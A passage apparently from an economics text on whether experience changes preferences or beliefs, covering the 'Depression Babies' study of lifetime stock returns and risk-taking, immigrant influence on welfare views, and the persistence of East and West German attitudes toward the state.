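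Natives may also learn from immigrants. In *The Seeds of Ideology*, Giuliano and Tabellini (2020) found more support for welfare spending in US counties that had historically received more immigrants. They suggest that the immigrants passed on their values. If so, the two groups may have been copying each other, and a researcher who treated the natives' views as fixed would misjudge how far the immigrants' views had moved. But people in the same county also live through the same good and bad years, so imitation may not explain all of the similarity in their views.

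### Living through bad markets

*Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) measured people's experience with a single number, the stock-market returns during their lifetimes. In American household surveys from 1960 to 2007, people who had lived through low returns reported less willingness to take financial risks and were less likely to own stocks. Those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their liquid assets into them.

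The comparison controls for age, survey year and household characteristics. If people became more cautious only because they aged, the old would be more cautious than the young in every survey. If lifetime returns matter, the difference between young and old should depend on the returns each group has lived through. After a decade of poor returns, the young should be more cautious, because they have experienced little else while older people have also seen better times. After a boom, the young should be more willing to take risks.

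Malmendier and Nagel find that recent returns influence people more than earlier ones, particularly younger people. The young might react more because the latest year makes up a larger share of their experience. If each year is weighted in proportion to the person's age at the time, the latest year makes up 6.5 per cent of a 30-year-old's total and 3.3 per cent of a 60-year-old's. A crash in which stocks return 30 percentage points less than usual would then lower the younger person's lifetime average by 1.9 points and the older person's by 1.

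Nagel told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) that such results could mean either that people who have lived through bad markets dislike risk more or that they expect lower returns from stocks.

The evidence for changed beliefs is stronger here than in the studies of redistribution, because people who had experienced low stock returns also expected lower future returns. Their forecasts could in principle have reflected caution rather than belief, if anxious people shade their forecasts downwards. Adam, Matveev and Nagel looked for such a bias in survey forecasts and did not find it (*Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*).

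The results for bonds also suggest a change in beliefs. People who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds, as we would expect if people learned about each kind of investment separately. A general dislike of risk would not obviously have this effect, since bonds are usually the safer choice.

Still, investors' decisions often respond only modestly to what they say they expect, so pessimism may not account for all of the difference. Separating pessimism from a change in preferences requires measuring expectations alongside choices. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2024) did this in *What makes depression babies different*, using an experimental market where investors earned money for accurate predictions. Investors' circumstances also complicate the surveys, because a crash can leave people with insecure jobs or debts that a list of household characteristics doesn't fully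 capture.

Malmendier and Nagel's measure of lifetime returns reflects a person's own outcomes only loosely. It assigns the same value to two people of the same age in the same survey, even if one lost her savings in a crash and the other never owned a share. The second person may have learned caution from a ruined uncle or from the newspapers, so the measure can't be used to separate imitation from shared experience.

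### Fifteen years of answers from the same people

Bowles holds that preferences can explain behaviour only if they last, and he cites work by Benjamin Bloom from 1964 showing that a range of personality traits are stable. The German household survey can be used to check whether people's views about the state are similarly stable, because some respondents answered the same questions in 1997, 2002 and 2017. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln found no further significant convergence, on average, between the views of the same East and West Germans from 2002 to 2017. The gap between East and West narrowed in those years mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

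People like Karin moved towards West German views between 1997 and 2002, but hardly at all between 2002 and 2017. If views simply followed average experience, the gap should have kept narrowing, because her years in reunified Germany made up a growing share of her experience. With the weighting used in the stock-market example, that share was 27 per cent in 1997, 40 per cent in 2002 and 64 per cent in 2017. It also grows if every year counts equally.

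High unemployment in the East doesn't seem to explain why the views of East and West Germans converged so weakly after 2002. When Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for the unemployment rate in each German state, the convergence became even weaker or reversed. Friends and relatives with similar views may have helped East Germans keep theirs. Perhaps, too, most of those who were open to change had already changed by 2002.

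The gap between two groups can stay the same while their preferences change, because both groups can move in the same direction, as East and West Germans did on most questions. Individual changes can also cancel out, as they did in the two choirs. To find out whether Karin's own views were stable, a researcher would have to compare her answers across surveys and allow for random error in them.
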